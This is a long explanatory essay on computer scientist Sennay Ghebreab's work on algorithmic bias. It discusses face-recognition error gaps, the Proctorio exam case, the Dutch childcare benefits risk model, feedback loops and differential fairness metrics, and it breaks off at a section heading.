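# Sennay Ghebreab on algorithmic bias, fairness and the idea that AI is neutral

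## Who Ghebreab is, and the door that would not open for him

Sennay Ghebreab is a Dutch computer scientist and professor of Socially Intelligent AI at the University of Amsterdam. He works on algorithmic bias, a systematic skew in a system's outputs that disadvantages some groups of people. Since the 2000s he has told students, schoolchildren and officials that it is a mistake to expect computers to treat everyone alike just because machines have no opinions. In his view, systems that learn from human examples pick up human prejudices and can make them worse, but they can also reveal hidden discrimination.

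Ghebreab comes from an Eritrean family and was six when his parents fled with him to the Netherlands. He grew up in Rotterdam, studied information systems at the University of Amsterdam and stayed on for a doctorate in medical imaging. His thesis, *Strings and necklaces* (2002), dealt with segmentation, which means getting a computer to find the outline of a body part in a scan. One chapter does this for the spine. According to the University of Amsterdam, he then worked at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam until 2005 and came back to Amsterdam, where he began comparing vision in brains and computers.

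He later founded the Civic AI Lab. According to the University of Amsterdam (2021), two universities, the city of Amsterdam and the interior ministry work together in the lab to develop AI to expose and reduce inequality in the city. He took up his chair in March 2023. By then he was also a member of the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism. *Rassendiscriminatie* (2022), a letter from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, lists him among its eight members. He co-chaired the commission's subcommittee that called on the government in May 2026 to stop profiling citizens with data.

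### From the meadow to the rule

Ghebreab's view of machines starts from research on people. For the 2009 paper *A Biologically Plausible Model for Rapid Natural Image Identification*, Ghebreab, Smeulders and colleagues showed 32 people 800 photographs, each for a tenth of a second, and recorded their brain activity through scalp electrodes. Half the photographs showed animals in their natural habitat. The researchers reduced each photograph to two numbers, one for how widely the contrast varied and one for how cluttered the scene was. Neither number indicates where things are in the picture or what they are.

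They used 700 of the photographs to build a model that predicts the brain's response from those two numbers. They then took the recorded responses to the other 100, averaged over the participants, and matched each one to the photograph whose predicted response was closest. The match was right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. The two numbers best explained the brain's response about 113 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which suggests that the brain registers the rough texture of a scene very early. The experiment did not test whether people then use that texture to decide what they are looking at.

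Ghebreab's favourite illustration of that step is how people recognise a cow. He told the Dutch trade magazine Computable in September 2019 that people cannot store everything they see, so they rely on patterns from earlier experience. They recognise a cow quickly and crudely, by grass-like colours and textures, because a cow usually stands in a meadow. He calls this a useful, learned prejudice.

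He says machines do the same. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, which researchers call training data. Each example usually has a label, which is the answer the system learns to reproduce. In most cases, a person has attached the label. In his keynote slides, *Artificial Intelligence Threat or Opportunity?*, Ghebreab (2022) uses two piles of examples labelled "Cow" and "Not cow". The software adjusts its own rule until its answers match the labels as often as possible, without anyone writing down what a cow looks like.

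Suppose every cow in the collection stands on grass and no other animal does. A rule that checks for green will match every label, and so will a rule that checks for the shape of a cow. Green is easier to find, so the system learns to look for that. It passes every test on photographs of this kind, then misses a cow on a beach. The labels were all correct, but nobody had collected photographs of cows away from grass or of other animals on it.

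Labels can also be the problem. A few slides later, Ghebreab replaces the cow with "Suitable candidate" and "Not suitable candidate". Unlike "cow", these labels record somebody's opinion. If recruiters have marked women down for years, a system that reproduces their labels perfectly will mark women down too. Ghebreab told Computable, in Dutch, that "what we put into the machine comes out again".

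The interview does not separate these two faults, which need different repairs. Adding photographs of cows on beaches would fix the green rule, but with another ten thousand applications rated by the same recruiters, the hiring system would only learn their prejudice more thoroughly.

### The revolving door

One evening in 2005, Ghebreab wanted to leave the university with a group through a revolving door fitted with a camera and image recognition. The door turned for his white companions but not for Ghebreab, who has dark skin. He told Computable that the system did not recognise him and, in the journalist's paraphrase, that it had "probably" learned only from photographs of white people.

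This account rests on Ghebreab's memory of an evening fourteen years earlier, retold by someone else. In the retelling, his companions are fellow students, though he had already finished his doctorate, and then colleagues in the next sentence. That inconsistency hardly affects the core of the story. The explanation for why the door didn't open is less certain. The interview includes no manufacturer's name and no mention of anyone inspecting the system, so the claim about its training data is an inference, and the word "probably" is justified.

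A pseudonymous columnist offers a rival explanation in *Civis sollicitus camera racisme*, published in the Dutch trade magazine Security Management. Dark skin reflects less light, the columnist writes, so the camera has less contrast and recognition is worse. The columnist concludes that every camera with face recognition discriminates by skin colour because of physics, not prejudice. The door failed in the evening, so poor light may well have contributed. The door may even have had no training data, since it could simply have opened at a fixed level of contrast.

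The repair depends on which explanation is correct. A trained system might need different training photographs, while a door with a fixed threshold needs better lighting or a better camera. Either way, somebody could have caught the fault by testing the door on a few dark-skinned people before putting it into use. But one failure on one evening cannot establish a systematic skew. That requires counting how often the door fails for people with different skin tones.

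### Counting the errors

Ghebreab then told Computable that things still go wrong. He mentioned phone software that mistakes dark-skinned people for gorillas, and self-driving cars that recognise dark-skinned people less well and so put them at greater risk of being hit.

The first of these certainly happened. The University of Amsterdam recounts that in 2015 a Google app categorised Black people as monkeys, and that Ghebreab used the uproar to start the debate in the Netherlands with a spoken column called "What computers can teach us about discrimination". Eight years later, a search for "gorilla" in Google's or Apple's photo app returned nothing, as Mulaudzi notes in a profile of the AI researcher Abeba Birhane. Blocking the word prevents the insult without improving the image recognition.

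The camera's purpose also matters. A door has to *detect* a person, an identity check has to *verify* that a face matches a photograph, and a police search has to *identify* one face among millions. A system can fail a dark-skinned person by failing to detect them or turning them away, as happened at the door, or by mistaking them for someone else.

In the classic study, published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested yet another task, guessing a person's gender from a photograph. Commercial programs got this wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Researchers still cite the study as the demonstration that error rates can differ between groups, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) does, but the products Buolamwini and Gebru tested are from eight years ago.

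A newer study, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), measured a failure closer to the door's. It compared products from five vendors that check a selfie against an identity document, and counted how often each one rejected a genuine person. The best product did so about 10.5 per cent of the time, and its rate for every demographic group was within 4.5 percentage points of that figure. Among the others, one vendor's product did worse for Black participants and one vendor's did worse for people with darker skin.

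This weakens the columnist's argument, because if physics made every camera struggle with dark skin, we would expect all five products to do worse on it, and most showed no discernible gap. It also limits Ghebreab's claim that the problem "still" exists, since it persisted in some products but not in cameras generally. However, the margin is wide enough to include rejection rates of 6 per cent for one group and 15 per cent for another.

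How a photograph is processed before matching can also affect the size of a gap. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) tested face matching on photographs compressed to about a kilobyte. The skin tone, sex and age groups that were hardest to match before compression were still the hardest afterwards. But compression widened the gaps between groups, barely with some file formats and severely with JPEG 2000. The researchers' own compression software also made faces slightly brighter, with a larger effect on darker skin, though at that file size the shift had not yet produced a gap in error rates.

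British police searches show a very large gap, this time in mistaking one person for another. Officers compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs, as Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe. Analysts tested the software and looked at how often it produced a false match. A December 2025 press report in the AI Incident Database gives the results at a lower setting of the tool:

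| Ethnic group | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |

That is more than a hundred times as many false matches for Black people as for white people. The figures are for ethnic groups, not skin tones, so they cannot establish that skin colour itself caused the errors. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. In the United States, mistaken face matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of the people arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant.

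*Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports an audit of widely used collections of face photographs, including CelebA and VGGFace2, that found too few darker skin tones. This makes Ghebreab's guess that skewed training data was to blame for the door more plausible, but does not confirm it. The collections are newer than the door, and an imbalance in a collection does not by itself show how much of an error gap it causes.

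The evidence on skin-tone bias in self-driving cars is mixed. In early 2019, Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern sorted pedestrians in street images into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups for *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. Detection software did worse on the darker group, and neither the time of day nor obstructed views explained the difference. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used photographs to compare the three lightest and three darkest skin tones on the ten-step Monk scale. Its detector did better on the darkest tones by every measure except confidence, which was higher when it correctly detected a person with lighter skin.

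The following year, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors for the effects of posture and obstruction instead of skin tone. Hidden legs hurt detection more than a hidden head or upper body did. Differences like these can distort a comparison by skin tone if one group in the photographs stands behind parked cars more often.

All three studies measured how well software finds people in images, and none counted collisions. After a missed detection, further camera frames, other sensors, the brakes or the pedestrian's own reactions can still prevent an accident. A consistent gap in detection would be a good reason to worry, but Ghebreab's remark about the risk of being hit goes beyond what the studies measured. *Inclusive algorithms at The NEMO Studio*, Amsterdam Data Science's announcement of a talk he gave, makes a stronger claim in the organiser's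 wording, referring to self-driving cars "that are more likely to hit black people".

### Who builds it, and who can complain

Ghebreab's main remedy in 2019 was to change who works on AI. He told Computable that developers should always build and apply it in teams with different expertise and backgrounds, and gave his mantra in English, "ai for all cannot be without ai by all". The door shows why this might help. People for whom it turns won't notice the fault, but a team that includes someone it fails to detect will soon find it. The argument is plausible, but the interview includes no comparison of mixed and uniform teams to support it.

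He later addressed datasets more explicitly. The 2022 slides list "lack of data representation" as a problem, along with a lack of human representation. They give figures of less than 20 per cent women and less than 5 per cent minorities, presumably among the people who make AI. Another question on the slides is whether communities take part in designing systems and correcting their errors. Around 2024 he told the University of Amsterdam that people feed AI data full of assumptions and biases, and that it needs unconventional thinkers, new development environments and new data. He has continued this work in a project that won 3.1 million euros from the Dutch research council. *Sennay Ghebreab to drive community-centered AI innovation in newly funded NWA project* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) describes him developing AI together with citizens and communities.

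Robin Pocornie thinks that better datasets will not be enough, a view she came to through an experience much like Ghebreab's with the door. In 2020 she was a master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, which held its exams online because of the pandemic. Students had to install Proctorio, a program that watches for cheating through the webcam and first has to detect a face. It sometimes failed to detect Pocornie's. She got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and the program occasionally threw her out of the exam, Erasmus Magazine reported in *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*. She suspected that her skin colour was the cause and complained to the university, which denied it.

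She took a discrimination complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Institute found that she had presented enough evidence to suggest algorithmic discrimination. It was then up to VU Amsterdam to answer that evidence. The university argued, among other things, that other students had also had trouble logging in, according to the Erasmus Magazine article *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all*.

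The final ruling came on 17 October 2023. It found that the university had not discriminated against Pocornie by using the software, but had discriminated in how it handled her complaint, according to Ad Valvas in *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. The NL Times reported in *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) that the ruling was not binding.

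That last headline is too strong if Pocornie's account is right. In *My fight against algorithmic bias*, Pocornie (2024) writes that the Institute found only that nobody had conclusively proved discrimination in her case, and left open whether the software might be discriminatory. The lawyer Nani Jansen Reventlow was angrier, and in *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies* she accused the Institute of believing technology companies over Black women.

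The case does show that an individual complaint is a poor way to settle this kind of question. One student's logins can fail because of the lamp, the webcam, the connection or the software. Finding the cause would require comparing many students with different skin tones under the same conditions, which a student locked out of her exam cannot do.

Pocornie therefore wants organisations to run regular bias audits, which are structured tests of whether a system treats groups differently and whether the difference can be justified. She also wants people to have a proper way to contest a "system says no" decision. It took her months just to find the right office at the university. She would let communities collect and manage their own data, and she would judge an algorithm by more than its output, including the working conditions in data centres.

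Much of this is close to Ghebreab's own view. His slides call for accountability and for citizens who help to correct errors, and they open with the line that fair AI "is not (only) about technology". Pocornie's objection applies to the narrower idea that the right photographs will solve the problem. It is easy to take that idea from the story of the door, but Ghebreab does not hold it. Her emphasis is different, however. His mantra is about who makes the system, but her trouble began after an institution had bought a finished product and did not want to hear that it failed. A more diverse team at the manufacturer would not have helped her find the right office.

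The British police case supports her. According to Wilding and Boffey, police forces complained that a more accurate version of the face search gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the version they knew was biased. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

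## The childcare benefits scandal and AI as a mirror of society

VU Amsterdam and the British police used software made by others, but the Dutch tax authority's benefits department developed its own model in 2013 to pick out claims for checking. The model later became notorious as part of the childcare benefits scandal. In his inaugural lecture as professor, *Infinity, Kaleidoscopy and Society*, Ghebreab (2023) used the scandal to argue that AI mirrors the society that builds it. His one-sentence account of what the model did is wrong in important ways, but the corrections mostly strengthen his argument.

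### How parents got into trouble

The Netherlands helps about 583,000 households pay for formal childcare. It pays in advance and checks later, so parents who have received too much must pay the money back. According to the Dutch data protection authority in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the benefits department focused increasingly on fraud from 2011, partly because of political choices. It went further after a scandal in 2013, when a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at a Dutch address and collected benefits in their names.

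Until October 2019, officials applied the law very strictly. If a document was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of their own share of the childcare bill, an official could reject the entire claim, stop the benefit and demand the money back. The finance ministry admitted this to parliament in December 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Parents who couldn't repay at once could ask for a payment plan they could afford, unless officials had given them the label "intent or gross negligence". Officials often did so on thin evidence, or simply because the debt exceeded a certain amount. Families could end up below subsistence level.

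Officials also targeted whole groups. A team known as CAF investigated childcare organisations it suspected of organising fraud, and the department could then review the parents who used them.

### Inside the risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the model ran every month, just before benefits were paid. It covered childcare benefit and rent benefit, with separate scores for each. In a November 2021 letter, the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) explained that the model gave every claim a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. They made the decisions themselves, without knowing a claim's score or the reason for it. During the review, the department withheld payment on new claims, sometimes for months.

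For childcare, the inputs included income, benefit debts, the parent's age, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, the type of childcare and its distance from home. Staff trained the model on thousands of claims that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The model derived its own thresholds and weights from statistical patterns in those judgements. For example, if claims with more than ten kilometres between home and nursery had more often been judged incorrect, a longer distance would raise the score.

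One input to the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though never enough by itself to get a claim selected. The model did not use dual nationality, since it counted anyone with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Accounts of the scandal are often unclear about this. The department removed the input for childcare benefit in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the use of this input unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it imposed fines totalling 2.75 million euros for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

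Leaving out nationality doesn't remove everything related to it. Another input was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the department used to work out how long they had been in the Netherlands. This is a proxy, a seemingly neutral variable that tracks a protected trait. The Ministerie van Financiën (2022) acknowledged the link to nationality only in April 2022. Its analysis found that single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those whom the model selected and staff then checked, compared with all recipients of the benefits.

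The "high benefit, high risk" rule was much simpler and worked separately. It selected childcare claims above a certain yearly amount. It did not use nationality, but people on low incomes receive the highest benefits, so the rule would likely have affected them more.

Some officials used nationality independently of the model. In July 2013 one of them requested a monthly overview of applicants by nationality, to spot sudden increases that might indicate organised fraud. In two investigations, the department asked for data on every applicant with a particular nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged this use of nationality in fraud investigations discriminatory too.

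### Did the AI flag tens of thousands of parents?

In the lecture, Ghebreab said that the AI system "falsely flagged tens of thousands of parents and caregivers for fraud". The wording is close to that of Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). But Amnesty wrote that the tax authorities had falsely accused these people as a result of the algorithm, while Ghebreab attributed the accusations to the algorithm itself.

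The benefits department has since counted what happened to the people its model selected, in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. These are the figures for childcare benefit from 2014 to 2019:

| | People |
|---|---|
| Selected by the model | 20,022 |
| Benefit stopped after review | 9,108 |
| Benefit lowered | 5,764 |
| Benefit unchanged | 6,728 |
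| Benefit raised | 1,753 |
| Recognised as victims of the scandal | 4,451 |

The outcomes add up to more than 20,022 because the model selected some people more than once. The count leaves out 2013, for which the records are incomplete.

"Tens of thousands" is about right for the number of parents flagged, but nobody knows how many were flagged "falsely". A stopped benefit doesn't prove that the claim was wrong, because officials stopped benefits for trivial reasons. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases that ended in a stoppage, they had asked for documents but never sent the reminder that the law required if the parent had not replied in full. Some of the claims, though, must have contained errors.

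The score measured the risk that a claim was incorrect, whether through fraud or an honest mistake. But the government itself blurred the distinction between fraud and mistakes. According to the State Commission's *Principes voor profilering* (2026), the cabinet chose in 2013 to treat a culpable failure to provide information as fraud in social security. The Council of State had advised against this because it wanted to keep the word for deliberate deceit.

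The last row of the table matters most. By the end of 2025 the state had paid recognised victims more than 1.7 billion euros in basic compensation, about 40,400 euros each on average, which implies roughly 42,000 parents. The 4,451 people the model had selected are about a tenth of that number. The comparison is rough because the figures date from different years and recognition is an imperfect measure of who was wronged. The Ministerie van Financiën (2026) was answering questions about possible overcompensation as recently as July. Still, the error would have to be very large for the model's selections to account for most of the scandal.

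The model may have affected cases beyond those it selected. In April 2022 the ministry corrected its earlier assurance that the CAF investigations had not used the model. A screening team had added risk scores to its assessments and could share them with investigators. It is unclear how much the scores affected the investigations.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports the department's study of whether officials treated people worse once the model had selected them. The department compared 600 childcare claims selected by the model with 600 selected by the "high benefit, high risk" rule and found no sign of harsher treatment. Excluding a group chosen because they were already known victims, 146 of 500 people in the model's sample were recognised victims, against 145 of 500 in the other. The comparison is limited because the department's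 own staff reviewed the files, though two outside professors supervised the design, and because the researchers had deliberately balanced the samples by outcome. With those limits, a crude rule about amounts seems to have caused people much the same trouble as a self-learning model.

This puts most of the blame for the severity on the law and the officials. The model selected who faced that severity, and it disproportionately selected poor, single and non-Dutch people. That is a serious harm even if reviewers treated every file alike. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, which seems about right.

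### The infinity mirror and the kaleidoscope

Ghebreab said in the lecture that the system "merely reflected and implemented" the government's dominant assumptions about ethnic minorities and low-income families. He took the mirror metaphor from Sabine Melchior-Bonnet's *The Mirror: A History*. He argued that mirrors have helped people over the centuries to look at and examine themselves, imagine something different and change. He suggested that AI could do the same for a whole society, because it draws on data about what everybody thinks and does.

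One of Ghebreab's examples comes from the comedian Bassem Youssef, who asked ChatGPT whether Israelis deserve to be free and got a yes. When he asked the same about Palestinians, the answer was that it is complex. Ghebreab took this as a reflection of the world's dominant view, which he called "not necessarily righteous". Two answers retold by a comedian are weak evidence of what the world thinks, and a chatbot's answers also depend on its developers' choices. But the example illustrates his hope that people who see society's faults reflected in AI will try to correct them in society.

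Ghebreab fears that AI will work like an infinity mirror, in which two parallel mirrors produce an endless row of ever smaller copies of the same thing. In his analogy, one mirror is the public sector, above all the universities, and the other is the private sector, above all the big technology companies. Together they build AI that repeats the same opinions and behaviour. A kaleidoscope has a third mirror, which for Ghebreab is civil society, meaning citizens and communities who help to design, use and improve the technology.

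The kaleidoscope comparison is a little shaky, because a kaleidoscope repeats the same few beads however many mirrors it has, and the pattern changes only when somebody turns the tube. Involving citizens has a similar weakness. They can bring in experiences that officials lack, but they can also share the officials' prejudices. The State Commission's report cites the national ombudsman's finding that society had called for fraudsters to be punished severely. A citizens' panel in 2013 might well have asked for a stricter model. Much depends on which citizens take part, and on whether they can stop a system or only comment on it.

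Ghebreab bases the metaphor on the idea of a cycle of oppression, which he takes from Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who wrote *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*. Children pick up assumptions about who belongs where from their parents and schools, and the law, the media and other institutions then confirm those assumptions until they seem normal. AI developed in such a society learns the assumptions and feeds them back into it. Freire's way out is also a cycle, in which people learn to see the pattern, connect with others outside their own group and build a different culture together. Ghebreab maps his mirror functions onto this second cycle, so that change leads to a new round of reflection.

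This explains his complaint that "AI is often blamed". He thinks blaming the machine spares institutions from examining themselves and leads people to call for a pause in AI when they should call for social reflection. The benefits scandal fits this view poorly because institutions did take blame. The scandal had already brought down the government when Amnesty published its report on the algorithm in October 2021, and the fines were imposed on the finance minister. Ghebreab doubts, though, that institutions learned enough. People could also use a pause in AI for the reflection he wants.

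His complaint better fits how the department divided the work. The model only selected claims for review, and the reviewers made the decisions without knowing why a claim had been selected, so nobody had to justify why one parent was under suspicion and not another.

### When a mirror becomes an amplifier

"Merely reflected" also omits a feedback loop. A system that selects whom to check produces the data for its own next decision, whereas a mirror doesn't change the face in front of it. Whether the loop preserves a skew or makes it worse depends on the rule for using the results of the checks.

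Suppose 5 per cent of households break some rule in each of two districts. Inspectors start with 600 checks in district A and 400 in district B, and find 30 cases in A and 20 in B. Anyone who looks only at the cases will conclude that A has 50 per cent more violations than B, although the violation rate is the same in both.

Suppose the inspectors now divide next year's 1,000 checks in proportion to the cases found. District A gets 30/50 of them, which is 600 again. The 5 per cent cancels out of the calculation, so the split stays at 60/40 for ever, and the inspectors' original hunch now looks like a finding. If they instead move 100 checks a year to the district with more cases, the gap grows:

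| Year | Checks in A | Checks in B | Cases in A | Cases in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 40 | 10 |

By year five, B gets no checks and appears to have no violations. The first rule reflects the old bias and the second amplifies it. Dividing the cases by the number of checks would expose both, since the result is 5 per cent everywhere.

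Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved a version of this for police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). In their mathematical model, software that learns from the crimes officers discover can keep sending them back to the same neighbourhood, whatever the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the effect without removing it, while correcting the input for how often police were in each neighbourhood removes it. The State Commission's report similarly describes government profiling as built on historical data and producing new data in turn.

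The benefits model had a loop of this kind, because staff retrained it partly on claims that the model itself had selected. Yet the best-documented effect went the other way. As the reviews produced more correct claims by people without Dutch nationality, the weight of that input fell until the department dropped it. The model learned from claims that passed as well as claims that failed, so it could pick up something closer to a rate than a count. The department also added some randomly selected claims, which help for the same reason. (The ministry suggests that clearer information, also in other languages, may have helped these applicants make fewer mistakes.)

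However, retraining could not correct the labels. If an official rejected a whole claim over a small unpaid contribution, the claim entered the training data as an example of an incorrect claim. The recruiters' labels in Ghebreab's slides have the same problem.

Officials' decisions created another feedback loop. After a review, officials could mark a parent for special treatment, which sent every later claim or change straight to manual review. They marked 233 of the 600 childcare claimants in the model's sample and 186 of the 600 in the comparison group. This rarely led to new demands for evidence, but a parent who had once come under suspicion was more likely to remain under suspicion.

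### What "neutral" can mean

In the lecture, Ghebreab called it an illusion that science can stand apart from society and produce "objective and neutral knowledge". Taken literally, this conflicts with a profile in Computable two years earlier, which reported that he saw ways to make AI technology neutral at its base.

"Neutral at its base" is the journalist's paraphrase, so Ghebreab may never have used the word. He may also have changed his mind. But the two statements are compatible if they refer to different things. A system can be neutral in the limited sense that it doesn't put one group at a disadvantage by some agreed measure. Engineers can test a system for this and improve it. Somebody still has to choose the measure and decide what the system is for, and no calculation can make those choices value-free.

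The benefits department's model was neutral in two senses. It applied the same scoring to everybody, and its "high benefit, high risk" rule ignored nationality. Neither settles whether it was right to aim the checks at people with so little money to lose, under a law that punished small mistakes so heavily. Ghebreab's modest goal is worth pursuing, but he would do better to call it fairness and say which measure of fairness he means.

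### Aligned with whose values?

His distrust of existing values also leads him to oppose much of AI safety research. This field works on value alignment, or making the goals and behaviour of AI systems match human values. In its announcement of the lecture, the University of Amsterdam (2023) summarised his objection that human values conflict with each other and some are undesirable. Ghebreab concluded that AI will do harm "despite and even because of" alignment. He wants people to first learn and align their values with one another, with the help of AI, and expects alignment between humans and machines to follow as a by-product.

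The benefits model is good evidence for the "because of" part of the claim. Its makers wanted it to find claims for benefits that their colleagues would reject, and it roughly did. If it had predicted those rejections perfectly, it would have matched the department's aims more closely without being any better for the parents.

But alignment researchers have considered this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes between aligning AI with people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. He argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, which is very different from copying whatever a society believes. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues tested one way of consulting the public. They had about 1,000 Americans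 propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a language model on the result. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model trained on the developers' own principles, and was about as capable.

This looks rather like Ghebreab's third mirror, built by the people he criticises. He could fairly reply that a thousand Americans don't represent the world, and that a company still decided what to ask and what to do with the answers. But his own proposal also leaves part of the alignment problem unsolved. Even if a community agrees on values like dignity and solidarity, it will still need software that reliably acts on them, and agreement alone doesn't produce that.

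## The Civic AI Lab and the use of AI to find hidden discrimination

When Ghebreab gave the lecture, he had spent three years trying to build fairer software at the Civic AI Lab. The lab opened on 10 December 2020, International Human Rights Day, with Ruha Benjamin of Princeton University as keynote speaker, according to the research platform openresearch.amsterdam. Two universities are behind it, Ghebreab's own and VU Amsterdam. The plan was for five doctoral students to work on education, welfare, the environment, mobility and health.

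The city provides the problems and the data. Computable mentions a project with the city's education department to find a fairer way to divide money among pupils and schools. In the University of Amsterdam's *Municipality, VU and UvA open lab for social AI* (2020), deputy mayor Victor Everhardt described another project that would combine data on births and youth healthcare to derive "predictive factors". The lab is meant both to expose inequality and to reduce it, but exposing inequality doesn't guarantee that it will be reduced.

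### Why public money

In 2019, Ghebreab was looking for funders for the planned lab. He wanted to join the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence, a national network that already had nine labs, all paid for by outside partners. Computable names the bank ING, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize and the police among those partners. Ghebreab wanted governments and civil-society organisations to fund his lab. He argued that a company's business model puts customers ahead of citizens with a right to equal treatment. He found it hard to imagine Google, Facebook or Twitter changing how they earn money to serve every group fairly. He said that even software meant to catch hate speech on such platforms had turned out to disadvantage some groups.

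He wasn't strict about this, since he was also talking to corporate foundations. In the same interview he said that government lacked the technical skills and staff diversity to use or regulate AI fairly, and might be running discriminatory algorithms itself.

The lab is in an awkward position because it looks for unfairness in public systems, while public bodies that own such systems help to fund it, suggest cases and provide the data. Entropy's *Civic AI Lab Launched* puts the city's subsidy at 400,000 euros over four years. There is no sign that the city has suppressed a result, but if it can choose which data to share, it could prevent unwelcome findings.

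Ghebreab also justified the lab's subject by citing *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), a study by Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues. The United Nations has set 17 of these goals for 2030, with 169 targets. According to Computable, the study found that AI's effect on the goals was more than 80 per cent positive, but negative for two of them, the quality of education and the reduction of inequality.

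Vinuesa and colleagues concluded that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets, or 79 per cent, and hinder 59, so at least 24 targets must be on both lists. The 59 can't all belong to education and inequality, because those two goals have only ten targets each. The figures come from experts' judgements of existing research, not from measurements of what AI has done to inequality. Inequality is still a sensible subject for a lab in Amsterdam, but these totals give no particular reason to choose it over the other goals.

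### Differential fairness

In the 2019 interview, Ghebreab said the lab would use the concept of differential fairness to reveal discrimination. The concept draws on the work of the American professor Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term intersectionality in the 1980s. Intersectionality is the idea that racism and sexism interact, so the harm they do to Black women is more than the two added together.

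Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, turned this into a fairness metric, a number that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups. They form a group for every combination of protected traits, such as sex and origin. Then they take each possible outcome and divide one group's probability of getting it by another group's. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome and every pair of groups,

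e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group i) / P(outcome | group j) ≤ e^ε

The system's score is the smallest ε that satisfies this condition. It is 0 when every group has the same chances and grows as the chances become more unequal.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, 100 from each of four groups, and invites these numbers of people to an interview:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority origin | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
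| Minority origin | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

The rate is 40 per cent for both men and women, and for both majority and minority origin, so ε is 0 when gender or origin is considered separately. But the combinations of gender and origin have rates of 50 and 30 per cent, which makes ε equal to ln(50/30), or about 0.51. Rejections have to pass the same test, but their largest ratio, 70/50, is smaller. Under the 80 per cent rule, an American guideline for detecting discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of about 0.22, so this employer would fail.

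But if ε is small for the combinations, it is also small for sex or origin alone. The rate for all women, for example, is an average of the rates for the different groups of women, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of those rates.

The metric also protects small groups. Another measure, subgroup fairness, multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Foulds and colleagues imagine a system that gives a good outcome to 80 per cent of a majority and 10 per cent of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the subgroup fairness score is 0.175, where 0 is perfect. If the minority is 1 per cent, the score falls to about 0.007, although its members are no better off. The metric's value, ε, is 2.08 in both cases.

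However, ε becomes unreliable when groups are small. If the employer had invited five people out of ten from one group and three out of ten from another, ε would again be 0.51, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. If it had invited nobody from one group, ε would be infinite. Small groups are hard to avoid, since two sexes, six origins and four age bands already make 48 combinations. A statistical model can smooth the estimates, but it requires some extra assumptions.

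A high ε doesn't prove discrimination either, because the majority women in the table may have had less relevant experience. Foulds and colleagues answer that such differences often result from unfair treatment earlier in life, and they assume that the groups have about the same potential. They also offer a version that allows for legitimate differences, such as students from different groups applying to different departments. Another version measures only the bias an algorithm adds, which would help to distinguish algorithms that amplify existing bias from those that only reflect it. Choosing among these versions requires a judgment, outside the formula, about whether an employer should correct for inequality it didn't cause.

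### Looking for unfairness, and simulating a remedy

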